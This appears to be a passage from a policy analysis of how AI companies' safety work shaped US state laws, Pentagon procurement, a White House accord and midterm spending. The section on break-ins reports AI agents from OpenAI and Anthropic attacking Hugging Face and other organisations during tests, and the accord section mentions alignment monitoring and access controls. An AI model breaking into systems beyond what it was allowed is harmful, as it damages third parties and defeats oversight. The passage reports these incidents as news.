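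Anthropic argued from its own experience that the state should not dictate what a protocol contains. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's policy, and their first attempt to apply it to a product launch still uncovered many ambiguities. Anthropic added that the proposed state agencies had never built an advanced model. This is the kind of help Hall and Deardorff described, since no legislative aide could have supplied it. But the ambiguities could also be a reason to have someone outside the company check how it interprets its policy.

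Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. The table compares the 3 July text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) with Anthropic's requests and with the text the California Legislature (2024) passed at the end of August.

| Subject | Bill on 3 July | Anthropic's request | Bill as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | The company decides what its protocol contains, and courts weigh its quality after a catastrophe | "Reasonable care", with the protocol's quality as one factor |
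| Fines for unsafe practice | For any violation from 2026 | Before harm, enforcement only if a company has no protocol, ignores it or lies about it, or if catastrophe is imminent | Only after harm or for an imminent threat |
| New regulator | A Frontier Model Division | Remove | Removed, with some powers going to an existing agency |
| Sworn certification | Under penalty of perjury | Remove the penalty | Penalty removed |
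| Protocols | Filed with the new division | Published with redactions | Published with redactions |
| Fine-tuned models (existing models that someone trains further) | Covered from 3×10²⁵ operations | Covered from $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | Covered from 3×10²⁵ operations if the cost also exceeds $10 million |
| Reports of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
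| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Required | Remove | Required |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2028 | No specific request | Yearly from 2026, under binding rules |

Anthropic influenced the bill. Wiener said the amendments took its concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). In a second letter, sent to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic said the amended bill was halfway between the original and the version it had proposed. It thought the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but wasn't certain.

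Some amendments made the bill easier to follow with little loss to the public. The July text required a developer to name, before training began, the tests and results that would show a model was safe. Training can take months, and testers learn what to look for during that time. The final bill required developers to record their tests before release, in enough detail for others to repeat them. Legislators also dropped a rule on uniform prices for AI models and computing power, which had little to do with catastrophes.

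The change to fines weakened the bill. Under the July text, if a developer spent $200 million on computing power to train a model and then ignored its own protocol, the attorney general could have sought up to 10 percent of that sum, or $20 million, for a first violation. Under the final text, the attorney general could ask a court to order the company to comply, but could seek the fine only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic had been willing to keep enforcement against companies that ignored their protocols or lied about them, so the legislature seems to have weakened this part of the bill more than the company asked.

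The decision to cut the Frontier Model Division is harder to judge. It removed an agency that might have written impractical rules, but also the staff who would have read the protocols with some expertise. The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" may have mattered less than the argument about it suggested, because the July bill already stated that reasonable assurance didn't mean certainty, and courts know the reasonable care standard well.

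Other amendments made the bill stricter. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists binding rules for auditors, penalties for auditors who misrepresent their findings, and publication of audit reports. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill, so he had an interest in presenting the amendments well, but all three are in the final text.

Russell Wald of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI told the Los Angeles Times that the changes were mostly about optics and appeased "a couple of leading AI companies", leaving the worries of universities and open-source developers largely unanswered. He had a point, at least about the short term. The $10 million floor for fine-tuning, which was meant to address some of those worries, would have exempted nobody at first. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, as the bill's main threshold implies,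 then the fine-tuning threshold of 3×10²⁵ operations corresponds to $30 million, three times the floor. The floor would have started to help once computing became three times cheaper, or if officials had lowered the computing threshold.

Anthropic's research gave it good arguments, but Wiener also needed the support it could offer. Much of the industry opposed his bill, and Anthropic was a large developer willing to back it in exchange for amendments. Meta, by contrast, told the newspaper's editorial board that the bill was very hard to fix. OpenAI had a published framework and months of contact with Wiener's staff, but it didn't ask for any amendments in its letter on the final bill. A company's willingness to make a deal probably affected the bill's text at least as much as its safety record did.

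### OpenAI's opposition and the veto

On the day Anthropic wrote to Newsom, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. It argued that only the federal government should regulate the most advanced models, because the risks of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are matters of national security. It also argued that state laws would create a patchwork of rules, slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. His reply was a little unfair, because OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing the protocols, though it didn't claim that the protocols were unworkable.

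OpenAI also cited its voluntary safety commitments in a letter opposing the regulation. It listed the promises that companies had made at the White House a year earlier, in July 2023, among the existing federal efforts to manage AI risks, although those promises were supposed to last until regulation replaced them. This resembles the effect that Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found for pollution, where voluntary measures reduce the demand for a law. OpenAI could fairly answer that it opposed only state rules for these models. In the same letter, it backed a federal bill to give the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law.

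A company's research record didn't reliably predict its position on SB 1047. OpenAI and Anthropic both had prominent safety teams, but OpenAI opposed the bill and Anthropic partly supported it. Elon Musk supported it, although his company xAI hadn't yet published a safety framework.

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He still wrote that California had a role to play and that developers must adopt safety protocols.

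Newsom's stated reasons don't closely match either company's letter. He rejected OpenAI's main argument and didn't discuss auditing or enforcement, the subjects of Anthropic's remaining complaints. He may have had other reasons, and eight members of Congress from California had urged him to veto the bill. But the veto is weak evidence that anyone's safety research had influence.

### SB 53 and the duties companies already met

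Exactly a year later Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's analysis, traces key parts of the law to a report by an expert working group that Newsom had convened after the veto. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so his objection about small models applied to it too. It differed from the vetoed bill in how much it required.

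SB 53 requires any company that trains a model above the computing threshold to publish a transparency report when it releases the model and to report serious safety incidents to the state. A company that also has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Companies have 15 days to report most incidents, but only 24 hours when lives are in immediate danger. Anthropic had requested the 15-day period the year before.

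The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.005 percent of revenue, compared with a maximum of 3 percent under the EU's AI Act.

Large developers already did much of what SB 53 requires. Sixteen companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and the leading ones regularly published reports on new models. The law added incident reports to a state office, protection for employees who report dangers, and a penalty for breaking or misrepresenting a framework. The penalty is probably the most valuable addition for the public, because nothing had stopped a company from abandoning a promise once it became inconvenient.

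California's SB 53 resembles the "safety core" that Anthropic described in 2024. Companies must have a framework, the state doesn't dictate most of its substance, and officials mainly enforce honesty. But Anthropic had also wanted developers to share liability if a catastrophe happened and their protocol fell short of best practice. It called this the core of its proposal. SB 53 left it out, and in that respect is weaker than what Anthropic had offered to accept.

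The resemblance doesn't mean Anthropic wrote the law. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The working group also recommended transparency, and the legislature had its own reasons to start with disclosure, having just lost a stricter bill.

An earlier version of the bill, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have required outside audits from 2030, leaving time for a profession of AI auditors to develop. The California Legislature's (2025) summary of the bill after amendments on 5 September 2025 listed frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but no audits. The amended bill was stricter in one respect, as the earlier text counted only risks to more than 100 people.

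Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three days after those amendments. In 2024 it had raised concerns about how California would run audits but had not asked for their removal, and it later backed an audit requirement in Illinois. So it might well have endorsed SB 53 even if the audits had stayed in the bill.

OpenAI instead wrote to Newsom in August 2025 suggesting that California treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal body such as CAISI. Accepting the EU code was a reasonable proposal, because the code's safety chapter requires more than SB 53 does. Accepting a federal agreement would have greatly favored OpenAI, giving it legal relief in return for voluntary cooperation that it could withdraw. SB 53 contains no such general exemption, but the request is still one of the clearest attempts by an AI company to use its work with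 government testers to get lenient treatment elsewhere.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53, and it takes effect in January 2027. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York first passed an audit requirement, which was then dropped during months of talks with "heavy industry influence". This is plausible, but Hochul may also have wanted to drop the requirement so that New York's rules would match California's.

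Illinois brought audits back when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It became the third state with a frontier AI safety law, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as largely modelled on the California and New York laws. The main difference is that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no comparable requirement in the other two laws.

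In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also backed SB 813 and AB 1405, two California bills on who should check AI companies. The table describes the versions that legislators introduced in 2025.

| Measure | Who is covered | What is required | Who checks | Company positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Framework, transparency and incident reports, whistleblower protection | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the attorney general enforces | Anthropic supported it. OpenAI wanted other schemes to count as compliance |
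| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers, with thresholds like California's | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | A new state office and the attorney general | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version |
| Illinois SB 315, in force from January 2027 | Mainly developers with revenue above $500 million | Similar duties, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | An independent auditor and the attorney general | OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. TechNet, an industry coalition, criticised the audits |
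| California SB 813 | Developers that volunteer | Certification against safety standards | Private bodies that the state approves | OpenAI and Anthropic supported it |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Registration and rules on independence | A state agency | OpenAI and Anthropic supported it |

In 2024 OpenAI argued that states should leave advanced models to the federal government, but it later supported an Illinois law with stricter checks than California's. It probably did so because the extra cost of complying had become small. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere. A company that already complied in California gained little by fighting the same duties in Illinois. Congress had also not produced the federal law that OpenAI preferred.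 OpenAI wasn't trying to repair its reputation after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, since the Illinois legislature had finished with the bill by 26 June.

The new audit requirement divided the industry. A TechNet representative told legislators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The bill still passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it.

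TechNet was right about the missing standards, and Anthropic seems to have shared some of the concern. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that late amendments addressed questions from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, a group called Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments clarified who may act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how auditors must protect company secrets. These changes made the law more workable. Legislators also delayed a key date from 2027 to 2028 and weakened the law by making clear that private citizens could not sue under it. The article doesn't attribute those two changes to Anthropic.

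The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights explains that the auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards. For example, if a company promises to test each model for 20 named cyber capabilities and completes 19 of the tests, it has broken its framework. A company that promises "appropriate" tests and runs three may pass its audit. Companies that expect an audit therefore have a reason to promise less, unless officials also examine whether the promises are good enough.

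SB 813 would address that problem by having outside bodies judge companies against standards the companies hadn't written. The original bill closely followed Ball's proposal, including some protection from lawsuits for developers that earned a certificate. Whether the public gains from this trade depends on how strict the certifying bodies are, and they would compete for developers' business. AB 1405 addresses a simpler problem. Its register and independence rules would help keep companies from hiring auditors with close ties to them.

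### Who pays

Critics of these laws often argue that they protect established companies from competition. In August 2024, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, told Wiener that SB 1047 would unnecessarily obstruct a competitive industry. One way to test the critics' argument is to apply the thresholds to four hypothetical companies, assuming that 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million.

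- A large developer has revenue of $20 billion and trains a model with 5×10²⁶ operations, for $500 million.
- A start-up has revenue of $30 million and trains its own model with 2×10²⁵ operations, for $20 million.
- A fine-tuner, also with revenue of $30 million, takes an open model that another company trained and adds 10²⁴ operations, for $1 million.
- A growing challenger has revenue of $100 million and trains a model with 2×10²⁶ operations, for $200 million.

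| Company | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | All duties | All duties | Yes |
| Start-up | None | None | No |
| Fine-tuner | None | None | No |
| Growing challenger | All duties | Basic duties, but no framework | No |

The start-up and the fine-tuner have no compliance costs under any of the three laws. The fine-tuner is exempt even though its product is built on a very large model, because the laws apply based on the computing power that a company uses itself. Anthropic likewise wrote to Newsom in 2024 that SB 1047 would affect companies like itself and largely exempt smaller ones. This is a convincing reply to the claim that these laws crush small firms.

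SB 1047 could still have hurt the fine-tuner indirectly. The fine-tuner depends on another developer giving away a large model, and the bill could have made that developer share responsibility for harm after others modified the model. Meta, which gave away its Llama models, told the Los Angeles Times that it was particularly worried about the bill's effect on open-source innovation. SB 53 creates no comparable liability, so this indirect risk mostly disappears.

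The growing challenger has a better complaint, because compliance would take a larger share of its revenue. If a framework team, reports and an audit cost $5 million a year, the large developer would spend 0.025 percent of its revenue on them. The challenger would spend about 1 percent once its revenue reached $510 million, roughly 40 times as large a share. The large developer probably had such a team before any law required one, so its extra cost is probably even smaller.

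But $5 million is unlikely to stop a company that can spend $200 million on training one model, and the cost of computing power keeps out far more competitors than the cost of compliance does. SB 53 is also easier on new competitors than SB 1047 would have been. The earlier bill had no revenue test, so it would have imposed every duty, including audits, on a company with no revenue. SB 53's revenue test leaves a gap, however, because a well-funded company with almost no customers could train one of the world's most capable models without publishing a framework.

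If these laws favour anyone, they favour large developers with safety teams over those without. This advantage is narrower than protection from start-ups, and perhaps deserved, because the developers without safety teams had been saving money by skipping safety work.

Auditing could be a larger advantage, depending on who defines it. A company that advises legislators on auditors' qualifications can sincerely recommend the methods its own researchers developed. Auditors trained in those methods will understand its reports quickly, while a competitor with a different approach must pay for more of their time. If only a few firms qualify, they will charge more and probably serve their biggest clients first. They will also depend on those clients for income, which gives them a reason to be lenient. The Illinois amendments are not evidence that any of this has happened, and the first compulsory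 audits there are more than a year away.

### When good practice becomes a duty

In 2024, officials could learn something about a company from whether it had a safety framework because, as Anthropic told Newsom, some developers still had none and others were vague about theirs. State laws have since made a framework's existence much less informative.

Suppose five of ten large developers are careful. Before the law, all five publish frameworks, and so does one careless company that wants to look responsible. An official who assumes that any company with a framework is careful will be right five times out of six. After the law, all ten publish, and the same assumption is right only half the time. A framework therefore no longer helps a careful company stand out, though the public is probably better off because it can read all ten frameworks and hold the companies to them.

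Officials might still learn which companies are careful by comparing how specific and demanding their frameworks are. When a false promise carried no penalty, a careless company could copy a careful one's framework word for word. Under SB 53 that would be risky, because the company would have to do what it had promised. But the law deters copying only if breaking a promise costs more than keeping it, and a fine of $1 million is small compared with the cost of delaying a major release.

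A careful company may support a law requiring safety frameworks even though it gives up an advantage in reputation, because its rivals can no longer save money by doing without one. A company that merely wants to seem careful can support the same law, especially once it complies with a similar one in another state. Supporting SB 315 in 2026 was therefore easier for a company, and weaker evidence that it was careful, than supporting SB 1047 would have been in 2024. No state had such a law then, and SB 1047 carried fines of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation. Anthropic stopped just short of endorsing SB 1047, and OpenAI opposed it. A developer that wants to distinguish itself now has to do something the law doesn't yet require, such as hiring an auditor before 2028 and publishing the whole report.

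## How Washington's treatment of AI companies changed, 2025 to 2026

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's "AI and Crypto Czar", attacked Anthropic over state regulation two weeks after California enacted SB 53, a law the company had endorsed. He wrote on 14 October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also mainly blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Anthropic had signed its first agreement with US government testers under President Biden, so the change of administration shows whether safety work earns lasting goodwill or only goodwill from officials who already want AI rules.

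Sacks was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had called AI "a real and mysterious creature". According to 404 Media, Clark wanted AI companies to be transparent about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns. These requests are mild, but to an official who thinks the danger is exaggerated, a company that describes it vividly and supports new laws will seem to be frightening people on purpose.

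Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Dario Amodei rejected the accusation a week later and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance. Clark and Amodei both answered partly by stressing how much they agreed with the administration, so they probably didn't expect Anthropic's safety record to persuade it.

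Sacks greatly exaggerated Anthropic's part in state regulation. A trade group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). One company can't plausibly be the main cause of so many bills, and even SB 53 had three advocacy groups as sponsors. His charge of regulatory capture needs different evidence about whether the rules served the public.

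In Werner's study of congressional testimony, the benefit of a good reputation varied with the policymakers' party, and something similar seems to have happened with AI companies. An official who wants fewer rules has little use for a company's advice on how to write them, but may still want its products. In July 2025, the Defense Department gave four AI companies, including Anthropic, contracts worth up to $200 million each.

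### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

*US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) traces Anthropic's work with the military back to June 2024, when the company put its models on classified government networks. Anthropic said it was the first company to do so with such advanced models. Staff reportedly used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

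Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told his department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and demanded that Anthropic accept such a term within three days. The company refused on 26 February.

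The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The government normally reserves that label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth made the formal decision on 3 March, and his department then gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Anthropic objected to mass surveillance on civil rights grounds and to autonomous weapons on safety grounds, arguing that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and would endanger both soldiers and civilians. A developer that studies how its models fail is well placed to make that judgement. The Pentagon saw a supplier that wouldn't provide what it needed, and by 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from eight other technology companies, including Google and xAI, on classified systems.

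Hegseth had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results.

| | Title 10 procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026 |
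| Effect | The department can't enforce this designation or tell other contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic | The department can remove Anthropic's products from its systems and keep them out of its contracts |

*Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the department had retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic. The appeals court considered the narrower question of whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (Steptoe, 2026), a law firm's analysis, lists the evidence that satisfied the majority: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people could die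 if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

The judges also relied on Anthropic's ability to influence a model it had trained and could, in theory, update. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment, and that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals. Anthropic's terms of use and its model's refusals distinguish it from its competitors, but this ability hardly does, because other developers also train their models and offer updates.

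In 2023, Altman cited GPT-4's refusals of harmful requests as a reason for senators to have confidence in it. In 2026, a court accepted a model's refusals as evidence of a security risk. Commanders have good reason to want software that works when they need it, but a company that trains its models to refuse some requests can no longer assume that officials will count this in its favour.

Seventeen former national security officials warned the appeals court that no company could keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department disliked might bring a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Their argument is strongest for safeguards written into a contract, because tests that a company runs before release don't restrict how the customer uses the product.

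*'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump supported the Pentagon in November and cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats from advanced AI. Anthropic had made such statements to win support for safety measures, and its opponents could now quote them to argue that the government should be wary of the company.

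Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). By early December the court had apparently not decided.

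The designation seems to have done Anthropic little commercial harm. Some defense contractors stopped using Claude, but Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May. The Pentagon contract could have paid at most about 1.4 percent of the February figure. The day after Hegseth's announcement, Claude was the most popular free app in Apple's US store.

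Anthropic could not have counted on that response when it refused Hegseth's terms. It risked losing a large customer and its business with that customer's contractors, so the refusal is better evidence that Anthropic meant what it said than any of its testimony. The refusal evidently earned the company some goodwill from the public, but officials punished the company for it.

### Collin Burns and Claude Mythos

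A government official also seems to have lost his job over the dispute. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, became director of CAISI in April 2026 and held the post for four days. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. Burns had moved across the country and given up equity in Anthropic to take the job.

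Some concern would have been reasonable, since the centre tests Anthropic's models and its director shouldn't have a stake in the results. But giving up the equity dealt with the most obvious conflict, and officials must have known where Burns had worked when they hired him. The *Post*'s explanation also fits the timing. Experience at a leading company often helps someone get a job at the agency that deals with it, and Burns's time at Anthropic presumably helped him, but it was apparently also the reason he was removed.

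That same month Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 partners because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. By early May, Mythos had reportedly prompted the administration to consider requiring a review of new models before release.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC in May that Anthropic's Mythos was "a separate national security moment" for the whole government to handle, because it could find and patch vulnerabilities. In November, the day after Anthropic's stock market debut, he told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The same article, citing CNBC, reports that the military had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after contract talks collapsed.

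Michael's two statements are some of the best evidence on whether research or capability gets officials' attention. Anthropic's research record was much the same in May as in March, when the Pentagon was trying to get rid of its products, but by May the company had Mythos, a model that officials thought they couldn't ignore. Safety research did play a part, because Anthropic tested Mythos for dangerous abilities and restricted its release. Officials might otherwise have learned what the model could do from an attacker. But if a company with no published research had built the same model, officials would surely have wanted to see it too.

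Officials' renewed interest also led to the June export controls. On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders in collaboration with the government, and a safer version, Fable 5, to the public. Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States, and Anthropic turned the models off for every customer until the controls ended 18 days later. In August White House staff presented their framework for testing models to Anthropic and other companies, so Anthropic had regained access to policymakers, though not much of their goodwill.

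### Break-ins by AI agents

The incidents of July 2026 damaged the reputations of OpenAI and Anthropic more directly, because their own models had caused harm outside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation, and METR found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and a fourth incident in September.

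OpenAI had limited choice about going public because Hugging Face had revealed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI could still have said very little, but in August it published a technical report on the same day as METR's independent account.

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. It had asked senators to require licences in 2023 and for light regulation in 2025, so this was its third position in little more than three years. The attack may have convinced its leaders that voluntary measures were too weak. They may also have expected new laws after that summer's events and preferred a single national law to a different one in each state.

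Three days later Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to hosting the evaluators, which it could do alone. Altman agreed that companies needed to pace themselves and promised to match the commitment, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. The promise could be worth more than another safety framework if the evaluators can report what they find, because they would see results that a company might prefer not to publish.

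Public admissions did not protect the companies from investigation. Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who had praised Anthropic's approach to training in 2023, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. But Axios reported that the FTC had started its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the disclosure can't have caused it.

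### The White House accord

In mid-September Trump was still dismissing calls for guardrails on AI. On 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called an accord on "super intelligence", its preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump had asked for "tremendous self-policing", according to ABC News. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force.

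As with the testing framework, Nvidia received an invitation even though it had no record of safety research. The two companies that had admitted break-ins signed on the same terms as the other four.

White House officials met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company agreed that by the end of the year it would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

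The research had more visible influence on what the companies agreed to do. They are to announce controls that monitor their models' alignment and prevent the models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. These controls address the failures that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported a few months earlier. The administration, whose AI adviser had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, was now asking for alignment monitoring, though probably more because of the break-ins than because of any paper.

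The accord should bring in external auditors about a year before Illinois requires them. But the Illinois attorney general can enforce the state's law, while the White House's announcement mentioned no penalty for a company that misses a deadline or hires a lenient auditor. The promises will require little extra work from companies that already monitor their models, but more from a company that has to build such controls in a few weeks, if anyone checks.

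### Whether disclosure earned trust

OpenAI and Anthropic kept their access after disclosing the incidents. They helped shape the debate over pacing, joined the accord, and briefed the United Nations Security Council. They also faced investigations, and European officials criticised them sharply. Officials seem to have wanted to hear more from the companies even as they trusted them less. Washington might have treated the companies much worse if they had hidden the incidents and someone else had revealed them, but there is no way to know.

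Other companies may conclude that silence is safer. In a hypothetical example, a company discovers that one of its agents has broken into another firm's computers, and outsiders have a one-in-five chance of finding out. Admitting the break-in would cost the company 10 in inquiries and lost business. Hiding it would cost 30 if outsiders found out and nothing otherwise. The expected cost of silence is therefore 6, so a company that cares only about its own costs would say nothing. If a law raised the cost of being caught to 60, the expected cost of silence would rise to 12, and the company would do better to report.

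Such penalties would help honest companies by removing their disadvantage against companies that stay silent. California's SB 53 already requires developers to report serious incidents, but its fines are probably too small to change companies' decisions.

The November 2026 elections made stricter reporting rules more likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they and outside groups want congressional oversight to cover how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Members of both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out why and inform Congress. An AI company could therefore gain access to legislators because of an accident, including its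 own. The caucus will need sources outside the company concerned to check the company's explanation.

### Campaign money

Companies and their executives were also spending heavily to influence who sat in Congress. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that favours light federal regulation, launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from investors in OpenAI. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules, followed a few months later.

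Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an associated non-profit. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the gift on elections. This condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift that pays for other advocacy can free other donors' money for campaigns.

Federal records show that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primary elections, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in New York City. Bores lost, although Public First spent about $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

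Leading the Future's victory over Bores also hurt the group. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of giving it a second $25 million. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said in October that he wouldn't give again. According to Sledge's analysis, only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
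|---|---|---|
| Wants | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Midterm spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided when NDTV Profit reported |

These results are weak evidence about which network's money was more effective, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won anyway. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes how Leading the Future lost the largest general election bet made by any AI super PAC, on a Republican Senate candidate in that state.

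The new representatives Public First helped include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 before the group existed. As Hall and Deardorff would expect, the group was helping an existing ally. Its money can't explain his views, though it may have helped elect him to Congress. Leading the Future had less success with Byron Donalds in Florida. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for his campaign for governor, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

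Public opinion probably limited what either network could achieve. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than it would help. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes Democrats who won by campaigning against data centres and technology companies. A legislator who believes voters want AI regulated may vote for regulation even without Anthropic's research or Public First's money.

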